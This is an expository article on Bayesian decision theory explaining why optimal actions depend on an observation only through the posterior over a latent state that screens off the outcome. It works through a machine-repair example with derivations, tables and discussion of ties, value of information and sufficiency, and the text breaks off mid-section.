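# Why Bayes-optimal decisions depend on an observation only through the posterior over a sufficient latent state

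## What does the claim say?

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how to reason and choose under uncertainty. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, builds it from two numbers, one for how strongly someone believes a hypothesis and one for how much they want a result. People who have to act seldom see the state that matters. A doctor, for example, sees a blood test and has to infer the disease. A basic result of the theory is that, under two conditions, such evidence affects the best action only through the posterior, the probability distribution over the hidden states given what the decision maker has seen. Someone who has worked out the posterior can therefore discard the evidence and still choose equally well.

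The result is well known and goes by several names. *Fuzzy Logic, Informativeness and Bayesian Decision-Making Problems* calls it the "Bayes principle", which is to find the conditional distribution given the observation and then take the decision that is best for that distribution. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, calls the map from observation to posterior the optimal "interface" between an agent and its environment. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) quotes a version for repeated decisions from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook: "the optimal action depends only on the agent's current belief state".

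### The parts of a decision problem

Suppose an owner checks a machine each morning. The machine is either worn or sound, and the owner cannot look inside. The machine's condition is the *latent state*, a hidden variable written Z with value z. The owner's evidence about it is a gauge that shows one of three readings, x1, x2 or x3. The reading is the *observation*, written X with value x. In general, the observation is whatever the decision maker sees before acting. The owner then takes an *action* a, either repairing the machine or letting it run.

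What costs the owner money is a breakdown. The *outcome*, Y, is the quantity that, together with the action, fixes the loss. It helps to keep the action out of the outcome, so let Y be 1 if the machine would break down that day when left alone, and 0 if it would not. The *loss* ℓ(a, Y) is a number for how bad the action is given the outcome. A breakdown costs 100 and a repair, which prevents it, costs 20, so:

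ℓ(run, 1) = 100, ℓ(run, 0) = 0, ℓ(repair, 1) = ℓ(repair, 0) = 20.

Simeone counts utility instead of loss, which changes a sign and nothing else.

An action can be a report or a choice to abstain, as well as a physical movement. In an example from *Decision Theory 1* (2025), a statistician's action is to report an interval for an unknown parameter. The loss is a penalty for the interval's length, plus 1 if the interval misses the parameter. Simeone counts abstaining and passing the decision to someone else as an action. The result of an action can also differ from what was intended, as when a hand misses its target. In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) account for this by averaging the loss over the responses that an intended action might produce.

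A *decision rule* δ assigns an action to each possible observation, for example "repair after x3, otherwise let it run." With three readings and two actions, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules, and the owner wants the one with the lowest expected loss, E[ℓ(δ(X), Y)].

Computing that expectation requires a probability of wear. *Decision Theory 1* first defines a rule's risk function, which gives the rule's expected loss for each value of the unknown parameter. Risk functions often cross. In the example, always repairing does better on worn machines and never repairing does better on sound ones, so neither rule is better in both cases. A weighted average reduces each risk function to a single number, with weights given by a *prior*, the distribution over latent states before the observation arrives. The owner's prior is 0.2 for worn and 0.8 for sound.

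A *Bayes action* after observation x is an action a that minimises the expected loss E[ℓ(a, Y) | X = x]. Weisstein's *Bayes Decision Rule* gives the usual method when the loss depends directly on the unknown state, which is to average each action's loss over the posterior and choose the action with the smallest average. If a wrong classification has loss 1 and a right one has loss 0, the Bayes action is to choose the class with the highest posterior probability.

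### The posteriors in the example

The gauge is informative because it produces the three readings at different rates for worn and sound machines. It reads x1, x2 and x3 with probabilities 0.125, 0.075 and 0.8 on a worn machine, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on a sound one. A worn machine breaks down with probability 0.6 and a sound one with probability 0.05.

Bayes' theorem turns these rates around, from the probability of a reading given wear to the probability of wear given a reading. For two hypotheses, the form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) becomes, in the present notation:

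π(worn | x) = p(worn) p(x | worn) / [p(worn) p(x | worn) + p(sound) p(x | sound)].

The numerator is the probability that the machine is worn and shows the reading x. The denominator is the total probability of that reading. After x1 the calculation is

π(worn | x1) = (0.2 × 0.125) / (0.2 × 0.125 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.025 / 0.425 = 1/17,

or a little under 6%. The same steps give the other two rows.

| Reading | Probability if worn | Probability if sound | Worn and this reading | Sound and this reading | Posterior probability of worn |
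|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.4 | 1/17 |
| x2 | 0.075 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.24 | 1/17 |
| x3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1/2 |

The readings x1 and x2 lead to the same posterior, although the gauge shows x1 on 42.5% of mornings and x2 on 25.5%. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reading if worn divided by its probability if sound. The prior odds of wear are 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is 0.125/0.5 = 1/4 for x1 and 0.075/0.3 = 1/4 for x2, so both readings bring the odds down to 1 to 16. The overall frequency of a reading doesn't affect the posterior as long as the likelihood ratio stays the same.

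For x3 the likelihood ratio is 4, meaning the reading is four times as likely on a worn machine. This only brings the odds to even, because worn machines are rare to begin with. Rescorla's medical example shows the same effect more strongly. A disease afflicts 2.5% of people, and a test for it gives the wrong result for 5% of those who have the disease and 5% of those who don't. Someone who tests positive has only about a 33% chance of having the disease.

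### The claim and its two conditions

Stated with some care, the claim is this. Suppose that the latent state screens the outcome off from the observation, and that the objective is separable across observations. Then any two observations with the same posterior over latent states have the same Bayes actions, and some optimal decision rule takes the posterior as its only input:

δ(x) = g(π(· | x)) for some function g.

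The proof is short and comes in the next section. The two conditions need explaining first, since both can fail.

The *screening-off condition* is that once the latent state is known, the observation says nothing more about the outcome:

P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) = P(Y = y | Z = z).

In the example, a worn machine breaks down with probability 0.6 whatever the gauge shows. The term "screening off" comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, an event C screens A off from B when A and B are independent given C, and the standard case is a common cause. Wear is a common cause here because it affects both the gauge and the breakdowns. The reading x3 and a breakdown (on a machine left to run) occur together on 10.4% of mornings, about double the 5.1% expected if they were unrelated. The association disappears among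 worn machines alone and among sound machines alone.

LessWrong's *screening off* gives an everyday example. If experts believe a proposition because of the arguments for it, their belief is evidence for someone who has not heard the arguments, but adds nothing for someone who has. The page also notes that the experts' belief remains evidence if it tracks the truth in some way other than through those arguments. Similarly, if the owner's gauge also reacted to the heat of the room, and heat itself caused breakdowns, the reading would give information about breakdowns that "worn or sound" leaves out.

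Many treatments never mention the screening-off condition because they set up the problem differently. Simeone and Straub and colleagues define the loss on the latent state. This amounts to setting Y = Z, so screening-off holds automatically, because nothing remains to learn about Y once Z is known. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) instead defines the loss on an outcome and conditions the decision directly on the observation, with no latent state. The claim concerns the case in between, where a latent state links the observation to the outcome that the loss depends on. In that case, the choice of Z is a substantive modelling decision, and a poor choice makes the claim false.

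An objective is *separable* if the decision maker can optimise it for each observation without regard to what the rule does after other observations. Expected loss is separable when the action can be chosen freely after every observation, and Simeone writes that the problem then "decouples across observations". Mottes and Brenner (2026), in *Optimal feedback control under stepwise equilibration and partial observation*, use the same fact in a physics problem, where a controller takes a noisy measurement of a particle and then shifts the trap that holds it. Their formula for the least expected work has the minimisation inside the average over measurements, so the controller solves a separate problem for each measurement. They add that randomising cannot help. For a given measurement, the expected work of a random choice is a weighted average of the expected work of each option, and an average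 is never lower than its smallest term.

Separability fails easily, for example when the owner has enough spare parts for repairs on only one morning in ten, on average. A repair after x1 then uses parts that the owner may need after x3, so the best action after one reading depends on what the owner plans to do after the others.

The claim also takes the prior and the likelihoods as given and does not address whether they are correct. An owner with the wrong failure rates would compute the wrong posterior.

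### What "only through" means

The owner can treat x1 and x2, which give the same posterior, as the same reading. Four of the eight decision rules give the same action after both readings, and at least one of those four is optimal, so the owner can ignore the rest. If two actions tie for the lowest expected loss, a rule that takes one after x1 and the other after x2 can also be optimal, but no better. Observations with different posteriors may still have the same optimal action.

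"The same posterior" always means the same posterior over a particular latent state. In an example from Liang (2022), *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, there are six equally likely states, and an agent may learn that the state is "1 or 2", "3 or 4", exactly 5, or exactly 6. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the event that the state is 2 or 3 after either of the first two messages, so those messages are interchangeable for a bet on that event. They are not interchangeable for a bet on the state being 1, which has probability 1/2 after "1 or 2" and 0 after "3 or 4". For this second bet, whether the state is 2 or 3 does not screen the outcome off from the message, so equal posteriors over that variable do not guarantee the same optimal decision.

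The observation still matters, because the posterior is a function of it. Without the gauge, the owner would be stuck at 0.2 every morning. Simeone notes that a forecaster who ignores the observation and always announces the prior is perfectly calibrated, meaning the announced probabilities match the long-run frequencies, but completely uninformative. Likewise, an owner who says "20%" each day is right about the fleet but learns nothing about today's machine. With the gauge, the posterior is 1/17 on some mornings and 1/2 on others, and it still averages 0.2 over all mornings.

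The claim also leaves open how the decision maker arrives at the action. A card taped to the machine, with three readings and an action beside each, can be an optimal decision rule, and whoever follows it computes no probabilities. Similarly, Straub and colleagues trained a small neural network to output the action with the lowest expected loss. The training used samples from the posterior, but the trained network maps the observation and the model's parameters directly to an action, so it solves the Bayesian problem only implicitly. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) describe agents with memory that learn over many tasks. Their Bayes-optimal behaviour emerges from training as the solution to an optimisation problem, without anyone building it in as a modelling assumption. According to Rescorla, theories of how brains might carry out Bayesian inference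 also allow a system to assign probability 0.6 to a hypothesis without the number 0.6 being written down anywhere inside it.

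## Why does the expected loss pass through the posterior?

The expected loss of an action after an observation is an average over outcomes. The decision maker can take this average in two stages, first over the outcomes that each latent state might produce and then over the latent states, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Under the screening-off condition, the first stage gives the same numbers whatever the observation was, so the observation can change the expected loss only by changing the posterior weights.

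### The derivation for finite sets

Let X, Z and Y take finitely many values, let x be an observation with positive probability, and fix an action a. By definition,

E[ℓ(a, Y) | X = x] = Σ_y ℓ(a, y) P(y | x).

This line assumes that the loss depends only on the action and the outcome. *On the Minimum Attainable Risk in Permutation Invariant Problems* (2021) allows a loss that also depends on the data, for problems where the data select some parameters and only errors in those parameters count toward the loss. Two data sets with the same posterior could then select different parameters and have different optimal actions. The line also assumes that x includes everything the owner uses to choose. If the owner reads the gauge and listens for a rattle, x must include both.

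Next, split each outcome probability by latent state, using the law of total probability:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) π(z | x).

This holds in any probability model. Substituting it into the first line and changing the order of the two sums, which is always allowed for finite sums, gives

E[ℓ(a, Y) | X = x] = Σ_z π(z | x) Σ_y ℓ(a, y) P(y | x, z).

The inner sum is the expected loss when both the reading and the state are known, and it still contains x. Screening-off removes it, by replacing P(y | x, z) with P(y | z). What remains of the inner sum is the *state-conditional loss*, the expected loss of action a when the latent state is z:

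ρ(a, z) = Σ_y ℓ(a, y) P(y | z).

The result is

E[ℓ(a, Y) | X = x] = Σ_z ρ(a, z) π(z | x).

The observation now appears only inside the posterior. Two observations with the same posterior therefore give every action the same expected loss, so they have the same Bayes actions. If screening-off fails, x stays in the inner sum and the conclusion doesn't follow.

For the machine, the state-conditional losses of running are 0.6 × 100 = 60 if it is worn and 0.05 × 100 = 5 if it is sound. A repair costs 20 in either state. If p is the posterior probability of wear, the expected loss of running is

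60p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 55p.

This exceeds 20 when p is above 15/55 = 3/11, or about 27%, so the owner should repair above that threshold. The owner can calculate the threshold before reading any gauge. A better gauge would change how often the posterior is above 3/11, but it would not change the threshold.

### The general form

Suppose the gauge shows a temperature to any number of decimal places. Each exact reading has probability zero, so the usual definition of conditional probability would require dividing by zero. We instead use a *regular conditional distribution*, a family of probability distributions, one for each reading x, that average back to the joint distribution. Bect and Zhu (2026) note in *Uncertainty functionals revisited* that such a family always exists for variables in a broad class of spaces, including the real line and ordinary Euclidean space. The family is unique only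 up to a set of observations with total probability zero, so statements about it hold "for almost every x".

With integrals in place of sums, the result becomes

E[ℓ(a, Y) | X = x] = ∫ ρ(a, z) π(dz | x), where ρ(a, z) = ∫ ℓ(a, y) P(dy | z).

The proof uses the *tower property*, the general version of averaging in two stages. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Posterior-First Neural PDE Simulation*, apply it to a simulator that receives a single snapshot of a physical system and has to infer hidden features such as its boundary conditions. (Their latent state includes the snapshot itself, so their ρ can still vary with x.) They first derive the distribution of the outcome given the observation, then integrate the loss over it. This order helps when there are infinitely many actions, because it leaves one set of exceptional observations for all of them. Proving the formula separately for each action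 would leave a different exceptional set each time, and infinitely many such sets could together have positive probability.

The integrals must also be well defined. Wang and Zhang assume a bounded loss, which is the simplest way to ensure this. Sevetlidis allows any non-negative loss, even one that can be infinite, such as the log loss. The log loss is −log q when a forecaster gave probability q to the event that happened, so it is infinite if q was zero. For non-negative losses the order of integration never matters, though the answer may be infinite. If the loss can take both signs, its absolute value needs a finite expectation, since otherwise the calculation can end in infinity minus infinity.

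A decision rule's overall expected loss is defined only if the rule is a measurable function of the observation x, and picking a minimiser separately for each x does not guarantee that. *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* (2020) raises this problem and uses conditions from Brown and Purves that rule it out, including a non-negative measurable loss and a compact parameter space. A minimiser may also not exist. For example, if the actions are the positive numbers and the loss equals the action, there is always a smaller action with a lower loss.

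Both difficulties disappear when there are finitely many actions. The decision maker lists the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one that minimizes ∫ ρ(a, z) π(dz | x). This choice depends on x only through the posterior, so it defines the function g in the claim that some optimal rule has the form δ(x) = g(π(· | x)).

### When the action changes the outcome

So far Y has been whether the machine would break down if left alone, which the owner's action cannot change. Suppose Y instead records whether the machine actually breaks down that day. A repair now forces Y to be 0, and the loss is 100 for a breakdown plus 20 for a repair. The derivation goes through with the action written into the outcome probabilities:

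ρ(a, z) = Σ_y ℓ(a, y) P(y | z, a).

Screening-off must hold for every action a, meaning that P(y | x, z, a) = P(y | z, a). In the example, ρ is still 60 or 5 for running, depending on the state, and 20 for repairing, so the threshold stays at 3/11.

The posterior in the formula remains π(z | x), which does not depend on a. This is correct if the choice of action gives no information about wear beyond what the reading gives, as when the owner computes the action from the reading or flips an unrelated coin. It would be wrong for old records of a mechanic who also listened to the engine, because among past mornings with reading x1, the machines the mechanic repaired would be worn more often than one time in 17. P(y | z, a) therefore has to describe what happens when the owner sets the action to a, which may differ from the frequencies in someone else's records.

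Alternatively, Y can be the whole list of outcomes, one for each action the owner might take. The action then only selects an entry from the list, and the original derivation applies unchanged. The earlier definition of Y left out the entry for repairing because a repaired machine never breaks down in the example.

### Minimising one observation at a time

The owner wants the rule with the lowest overall expected loss, and the derivation compares actions after a single reading. The two problems have the same solution because the overall expected loss is a weighted sum with one term for each reading:

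E[ℓ(δ(X), Y)] = Σ_x P(x) E[ℓ(δ(x), Y) | X = x].

Each term depends on the rule only through the action the rule assigns to that term's reading. Changing the action after x3 does not change the terms for x1 and x2, so minimizing each term separately minimizes the sum.

| Reading | Probability of reading | Posterior probability of worn | Expected loss of running | Expected loss of repairing | Best action | Contribution to overall risk |
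|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.425 | 1/17 | 8.24 | 20 | run | 3.5 |
| x2 | 0.255 | 1/17 | 8.24 | 20 | run | 2.1 |
| x3 | 0.32 | 1/2 | 32.5 | 20 | repair | 6.4 |

The best rule is to run the machine after x1 and x2 and repair it after x3, which gives an overall risk of 3.5 + 2.1 + 6.4 = 12. Without a gauge, the owner would have p = 0.2 every morning and would always let the machine run, with an expected loss of 5 + 55 × 0.2 = 16.

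Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, gives the general form of the argument. A statistician can average a rule's losses within each state and then over the prior, or average them after each observation and then over the observations. Both orders give the same total. The second allows the minimisation to move inside the average:

min over rules of E[ℓ(δ(X), Y)] = E[ min over actions of E[ℓ(a, Y) | X] ].

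The first order provides a check on the table. On a worn machine, the best rule runs 20% of the time and repairs 80% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28. On a sound machine, the expected loss is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. Weighting by the prior gives 0.2 × 28 + 0.8 × 8 = 12 again. Lim studies decision makers who hold a set of priors and guard against the worst of them. Their objective is not separable, and the equation generally fails for them.

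Conversely, an optimal rule must pick a Bayes action for almost every observation. Oates, Cockayne and colleagues (2019) state both directions in *Optimality Criteria for Probabilistic Numerical Methods*. Suppose a rule picks something worse on a set of observations with positive probability. Replacing its choices there with Bayes actions strictly lowers the overall risk, so the rule was not optimal. This argument requires the lowest risk to be finite, because if every rule has infinite risk, all of them tie. The statement says "almost" because mistakes on a set of observations with probability zero do not change the overall risk.

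Working one observation at a time also takes much less work. With two actions and 20 possible readings, there are 2²⁰ rules, more than a million, but the owner needs only 20 comparisons. Morais and Pillow (2022) use the same equivalence in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* to avoid what they call a "cumbersome optimization" over whole decision functions.

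Oates and colleagues give an example in which fixing the observation reduces an infinite-dimensional problem to choosing a single number. The latent state is an unknown continuous curve on the interval from 0 to 1, the observation is its height at a few points, and the action is an estimate of the area under it. The loss is the squared error. A decision rule is any function from lists of heights to numbers, and the set of such functions is infinite-dimensional. For one particular list of heights, however, the decision is a single number, and the best choice under squared error is the posterior mean of the area. If the prior is Brownian motion, a standard model of a random jagged path, the expected curve between two known points is a straight line. The posterior mean is therefore the total area of the trapezoids under those lines, so the optimal decision rule is the trapezoidal rule of elementary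 calculus.

### Ties

The claim is that *some* optimal rule depends only on the posterior. When actions tie, other optimal rules may depend on more. If a repair cost 140/17, or about 8.24, running and repairing would have exactly the same expected loss after x1 and after x2. A rule that repairs after x1 and runs after x2 would then be optimal, but it couldn't be followed from the posterior alone, which is 1/17 in both cases.

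A rule that chooses different actions for two observations with the same posterior gains nothing by doing so. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, an essay on whether a good controller must contain a model of what it controls, argues informally that the two observations pose the same maximisation problem, so the decision maker "might as well" solve it the same way both times. The essay treats any further variation as unnecessary complexity. Randomising doesn't help either. *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (2017) proves that if any optimal rule exists, there is also one that never randomises.

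Sevetlidis notes that if the Bayes action is unique for almost every observation, all optimal rules agree almost surely. One of these rules is a function of the posterior, so every optimal rule is too, except on a set of observations with probability zero. Without uniqueness, an optimal rule may not be a function of the posterior, but this can happen only if several observations share a posterior at which actions tie. With a repair cost of 32.5, the owner would be indifferent only after x3, so every optimal rule would still be a function of the posterior.

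Using a loss that is strictly convex in the action, such as squared error, is a standard way to make the optimal action unique. If two different actions tied for the lowest expected loss, the action halfway between them would have a strictly lower expected loss, which is a contradiction. *On the Minimum Attainable Risk in Permutation Invariant Problems* lists two further conditions, taken from a textbook by Lehmann and Casella. The lowest risk must be finite, and any event with probability zero overall must also have probability zero under each parameter value. The owner has only two actions and no halfway repair, so the two can tie, but only when the posterior is exactly 3/11.

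### The posterior as a summary for prediction

The derivation used the loss only at the end. Before that, it had already shown that the *predictive distribution*, the distribution of the outcome given the observation, is a function of the posterior:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | z) π(z | x).

If the machine is left to run, the probability of a breakdown is 1/17 × 0.6 + 16/17 × 0.05, or about 8.2%, after either x1 or x2, and 32.5% after x3. *Admissibility of a posterior predictive decision rule* (2015) applies this to decisions about a future quantity. A Bayes rule averages the loss over the predictive distribution, with the unknown parameter integrated out. This is the same calculation as before with the sums in the other order, so it gives the same action.

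Y is therefore independent of X given the posterior, so once the posterior is known, the reading adds no information about the outcome. To show this, let Π be the posterior as a random quantity, which in the example is 1/17 on 68% of mornings and 1/2 on the other 32%. The reading determines Π, so P(y | X, Π) = P(y | X). The right-hand side depends on the reading only through Π, so it equals P(y | Π). By screening-off, the reading also adds no information once the latent state is known, but the owner never sees the latent state and can always compute the posterior.

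Shalizi (2003), in *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks*, expresses this kind of independence with *mutual information*. I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y on average, and is zero only if the two are independent. Processing data cannot add information, so I(Π; Y) is at most I(X; Y). The chain rule for mutual information gives the exact difference:

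I(X; Y) = I(Π; Y) + I(X; Y | Π).

The last term is zero because Y is independent of X given Π. Hence

I(Π; Y) = I(X; Y).

In the machine example, both sides are about 0.064 bits. The gauge reading has an entropy of 1.55 bits, and the posterior has an entropy of 0.90 bits. The 0.65 bits that the owner discards only distinguish x1 from x2, which is irrelevant to breakdowns.

This holds before anyone chooses a loss, so the same posterior works for every loss that depends on the action and Y. An insurer with quite different costs could use the owner's posteriors. Shalizi credits Blackwell and Girshick (1954) with the general statement that, for any loss, an optimal predictor needs only a summary that keeps all the information about the outcome.

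The posterior can replace only the part of the observation that would add no information about the outcome if the latent state were known. In Morais and Pillow's setting, the latent state is the unknown parameters of a statistical model. The decision maker has training data and a new input, and wants to predict the output for that input. The posterior over the parameters fully replaces the training data, but the decision maker still needs the new input because the output depends on it directly, even when the parameters are known.

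### Why free information cannot hurt on average

Write L(p) for the lowest expected loss when the probability of wear is p. In the machine example,

L(p) = min(5 + 55p, 20).

Its graph rises in a straight line from 5 to 20 at p = 3/11 and is flat after that. The function is *concave*, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never lies above the graph. This is true in any problem of this kind, because each action's expected loss is linear in the posterior and the minimum of linear functions is concave.

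Posteriors also average back to the prior, because Σ_x P(x) π(z | x) is just the total probability of z. An observation therefore spreads the decision maker's probability out around the prior without moving its average. Jensen's inequality states that for a concave function, the average of the values is at most the value at the average:

E[L(Π)] ≤ L(prior).

The left side is the risk with the observation, and the right side is the risk without it. For the machine, they are 12 and 16. At p = 0.2, the straight line joining the graph's points at p = 1/17 and p = 1/2 has height 12, and the graph itself has height 16.

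More directly, a decision maker who receives a free observation can ignore it, so the best rule with the observation is at least as good as the best action without it.

The inequality holds for the average over mornings. After x3 the owner expects to lose 20, more than the 16 expected before looking, because x3 makes wear more likely. The reading still helps, since an owner who ran the machine anyway would expect to lose 32.5. The inequality also assumes that the reading is free, and a gauge that costs more than 4 per morning is not worth reading. Seeing the wear directly would lower the risk to 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8, so the gauge achieves half the reduction that a perfect inspection would.

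In *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, De Lara and Gossner (2019) show that information has zero value exactly when some action that was optimal under the prior stays optimal at almost every posterior. They count payoffs instead of losses, so the concave function becomes convex. A poor gauge that moved the owner's probability from 0.2 to either 0.1 or 0.25 would be informative about wear but have zero value, because both probabilities are below 3/11 and the owner would run the machine either way.

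In their example, an agent chooses between two gambles and a safe action that pays 2. One gamble pays 3 in the first state and nothing in the second, and the other pays nothing in the first and 2.5 in the second. The safe action is best while the probability of the second state is between 1/3 and 4/5. If that probability starts at 1/2, an observation that moves it to 0.4 or 0.6 doesn't raise the expected payoff, because the safe action is still best. An observation that is equally likely to move it to 0.1 or 0.9 raises the expected payoff from 2 to 2.475.

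Information helps most when someone is undecided. When two actions tie, the graph of the lowest expected loss has a kink, so even a small shift in probability lowers the average loss in proportion to its size. An owner whose probability starts at exactly 3/11 and is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.01 saves 0.275 on average. Away from the kink, a shift that small would save nothing. De Lara and Gossner find that when the best action varies smoothly with the posterior, as it does when someone reports a probability under squared error, the gain is roughly proportional to the square of the shift, so halving the shift cuts the gain to about a quarter.

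In 1962, Morris DeGroot introduced the idea of measuring information by the drop in expected loss, which *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) calls "statistical information". He started from a general measure of uncertainty and asked when an observation lowers it on average. For finitely many states, every possible observation does so exactly when the measure is concave.

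Bect and Zhu show that when there are infinitely many states, concavity no longer guarantees that an observation won't increase uncertainty on average. Their counterexample is a concave measure of uncertainty that sums q(1 − q) over all exact values, where q is the probability of each value. If a quantity has a continuous distribution, every exact value has probability zero, so the measure is zero. Now suppose the distribution is symmetric around zero and someone learns the quantity's size but not its sign. Two values remain, each with probability 1/2, so the measure rises to 1/2 whatever the size turns out to be.

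The lowest expected loss has no such problem, even with infinitely many states, as long as the loss is non-negative and measurable. For any fixed action, the posterior expected loss averages to the prior expected loss. Choosing the best action after each observation cannot raise that average, and this argument doesn't need any version of Jensen's inequality. For finitely many states, Bect and Zhu also prove a converse, that every non-negative concave measure of uncertainty is the lowest expected loss in some decision problem. For example, Shannon entropy is the lowest expected log loss of a forecaster who must announce a probability for each state.

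## When is a latent state sufficient for the task?

The derivation relied on screening-off. When screening-off fails, a posterior over the latent state can still be useful, but the decision maker also has to keep the observation.

Under screening-off, Y is independent of X given Z, and the posterior alone is enough to choose an action. A latent state is *sufficient given the observation* if Z and X together carry everything about the world that affects Y. The decision maker then needs the pair (x, π(· | x)). The two conditions are easy to confuse because both lead to a formula that averages a loss over π(z | x), and the formulas differ only in whether that loss still depends on x.

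### A reading that also signals heat

Suppose the gauge shows x2 only when the room is hot, and x1 or x3 only when it is cool. Heat raises a sound machine's breakdown probability from 0.05 to 0.30, while a worn machine breaks down with probability 0.6 either way. The gauge produces its readings at the same rates as before, so the posterior probability of wear is still 1/17 after both x1 and x2. (These rates imply that the room is hot on 30% of mornings with a sound machine and 7.5% with a worn one, perhaps because a sound machine runs faster and gives off more heat.)

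The expected loss of running is now

after x1: (1/17) × 60 + (16/17) × 5 = 8.24,

after x2: (1/17) × 60 + (16/17) × 30 = 31.8.

| Reading | Posterior probability of worn | Breakdown probability if sound | Expected loss of running | Expected loss of repairing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/17 | 0.05 | 8.24 | 20 | run |
| x2 | 1/17 | 0.30 | 31.8 | 20 | repair |
| x3 | 1/2 | 0.05 | 32.5 | 20 | repair |

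The best rule runs the machine after x1 and repairs it after x2, at an average cost of 3.5 + 5.1 + 6.4 = 15 per morning. An owner who keeps only the posterior over wear has to take the same action after x1 and x2. The best such rule runs the machine after both, at an average cost of 3.5 + 8.1 + 6.4 = 18 per morning.

The mistake could be hard to notice because past records would correctly show that sound machines break down on 12.5% of mornings overall. That figure averages the 5% rate on cool mornings and the 30% rate on hot ones. An owner who used it would calculate an expected loss of 15.3 for running after either reading, which is nearly twice the true expected loss after x1 and about half the true expected loss after x2.

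An owner who sometimes opened up the machines could find the problem. Screening-off implies that sound machines left to run break down equally often after x1 and x2, but over 50 such mornings with each reading, the expected number of breakdowns is 2.5 after x1 and 15 after x2.

### Two repairs

One solution is to add heat to the latent state, which then has four values: worn and hot, worn and cool, sound and hot, and sound and cool. After x1, the posterior puts 1/17 on worn and cool and 16/17 on sound and cool. After x2, it puts 1/17 on worn and hot and 16/17 on sound and hot, so the two readings no longer share a posterior. Screening-off holds again because someone who knows both the wear and the heat learns nothing more about breakdowns from the gauge.

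The other repair is to leave the latent state alone and carry x alongside the posterior. The state-conditional loss then depends on the reading:

ρₓ(a, z) = E[ℓ(a, Y) | X = x, Z = z],

E[ℓ(a, Y) | X = x] = Σ_z ρₓ(a, z) π(z | x).

If a machine is sound and is left to run, ρₓ is 5 after x1 and 30 after x2. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the same choice to engineers who track a physical system from sensor readings. If a delay, or memory in a motor, breaks their model's independence assumptions, they must include that delay or memory "in the state or conditioning record".

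In this example the two repairs hold the same information. *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, by Ong, Png and colleagues, uses a standard version of this equivalence to save computation in robot planning. They split a robot's state into a part it sees exactly and a part it doesn't. The robot's probability distribution over the full state then consists of the visible part's value and a distribution over the hidden part. With two binary variables, the distributions over all four combinations form a tetrahedron. If one variable is visible, the robot's distribution must lie on one of two opposite edges. For the owner, one edge is "cool" and the other is "hot", and x1 and x2 lead to the same position, 1/17, on different edges.

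Observing part of the state directly can greatly reduce the size of the distribution an agent must track. For example, if an underwater vehicle has 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations, a distribution over its full state has 12,500 entries. When a pressure sensor and a gyroscope give the depth and orientation, the vehicle needs only a distribution over the 100 positions and a record of which of the 125 combinations of depth and orientation it is in. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) similarly pairs the current physical state with the posterior over environments for learning in an unknown environment.

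The repairs differ in what the owner has to know beforehand. With heat in the latent state, the owner needs only four breakdown rates, however many readings the gauge has. Carrying x requires a rate for every combination of reading and wear, which would be 40 rates for a gauge with 20 readings. But carrying x works even if the owner doesn't know that heat is why x2 is bad news, because records of breakdowns by reading and wear would be enough.

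### How the two conditions are related

Let W be the full state of the world, including the observation, so that X is a function of W. Z is sufficient given the observation if Y is independent of W given X and Z. In the heat example, the gauge reading fixes the heat, so W consists of the machine's condition and the reading. Wear and the reading make up all of W, so wear is sufficient given the observation, even though it does not screen off the reading.

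The reverse can also happen. In the original example, without heat, suppose that a tenth of sound machines are low on oil. These break down with probability 0.32 and the other sound machines with probability 0.02, for an average of 0.05. If the gauge doesn't respond to oil, wear still screens off the reading, and the posterior over wear is enough. But wear and the reading together don't include the oil level, which affects breakdowns, so neither condition implies the other.

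A single stronger condition combines them: Y is independent of W given Z. The rules for manipulating such statements appear, with proofs, in work by Constantinou and Dawid (2015), in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference*. If the stronger condition holds, their "decomposition" rule gives independence from any function of W, including X, which is screening-off. Their "weak union" rule allows X to move behind the conditioning bar, which gives sufficiency given the observation. In the other direction, their "contraction" rule recovers the stronger condition from the other two:

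P(y | w, x, z) = P(y | x, z) = P(y | z).

The first equality is sufficiency given the observation and the second is screening-off.

The pair (x, posterior) always fixes the expected loss of every action, because x alone does. The sufficiency condition is useful because it makes P(y | x, z) stable. When Z is sufficient given the observation, this probability is the same for every world with that x and z, so it does not depend on how common those worlds are. An engineer can learn it once, or calculate it from physics, and combine it with a new posterior when the prior changes. In the oil example, the probability does depend on the prior. If the share of sound machines with low oil rises from 10% to 20%, the breakdown rate for sound machines rises from 5% to 8%, and the owner has to revise it even though the posterior over wear is unchanged.

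### Wang and Zhang's minimal state

The full world state is sufficient for every task, but it usually contains far more than the tasks require. Wang and Zhang construct the smallest latent state that is sufficient for a given list of tasks. In their simulator setting, the full world state w produces the snapshot x through an observation map, x = O(w). Each task τ has its own target variable Y^τ, such as the field at a later time, an unknown coefficient in the equations, or the type of boundary.

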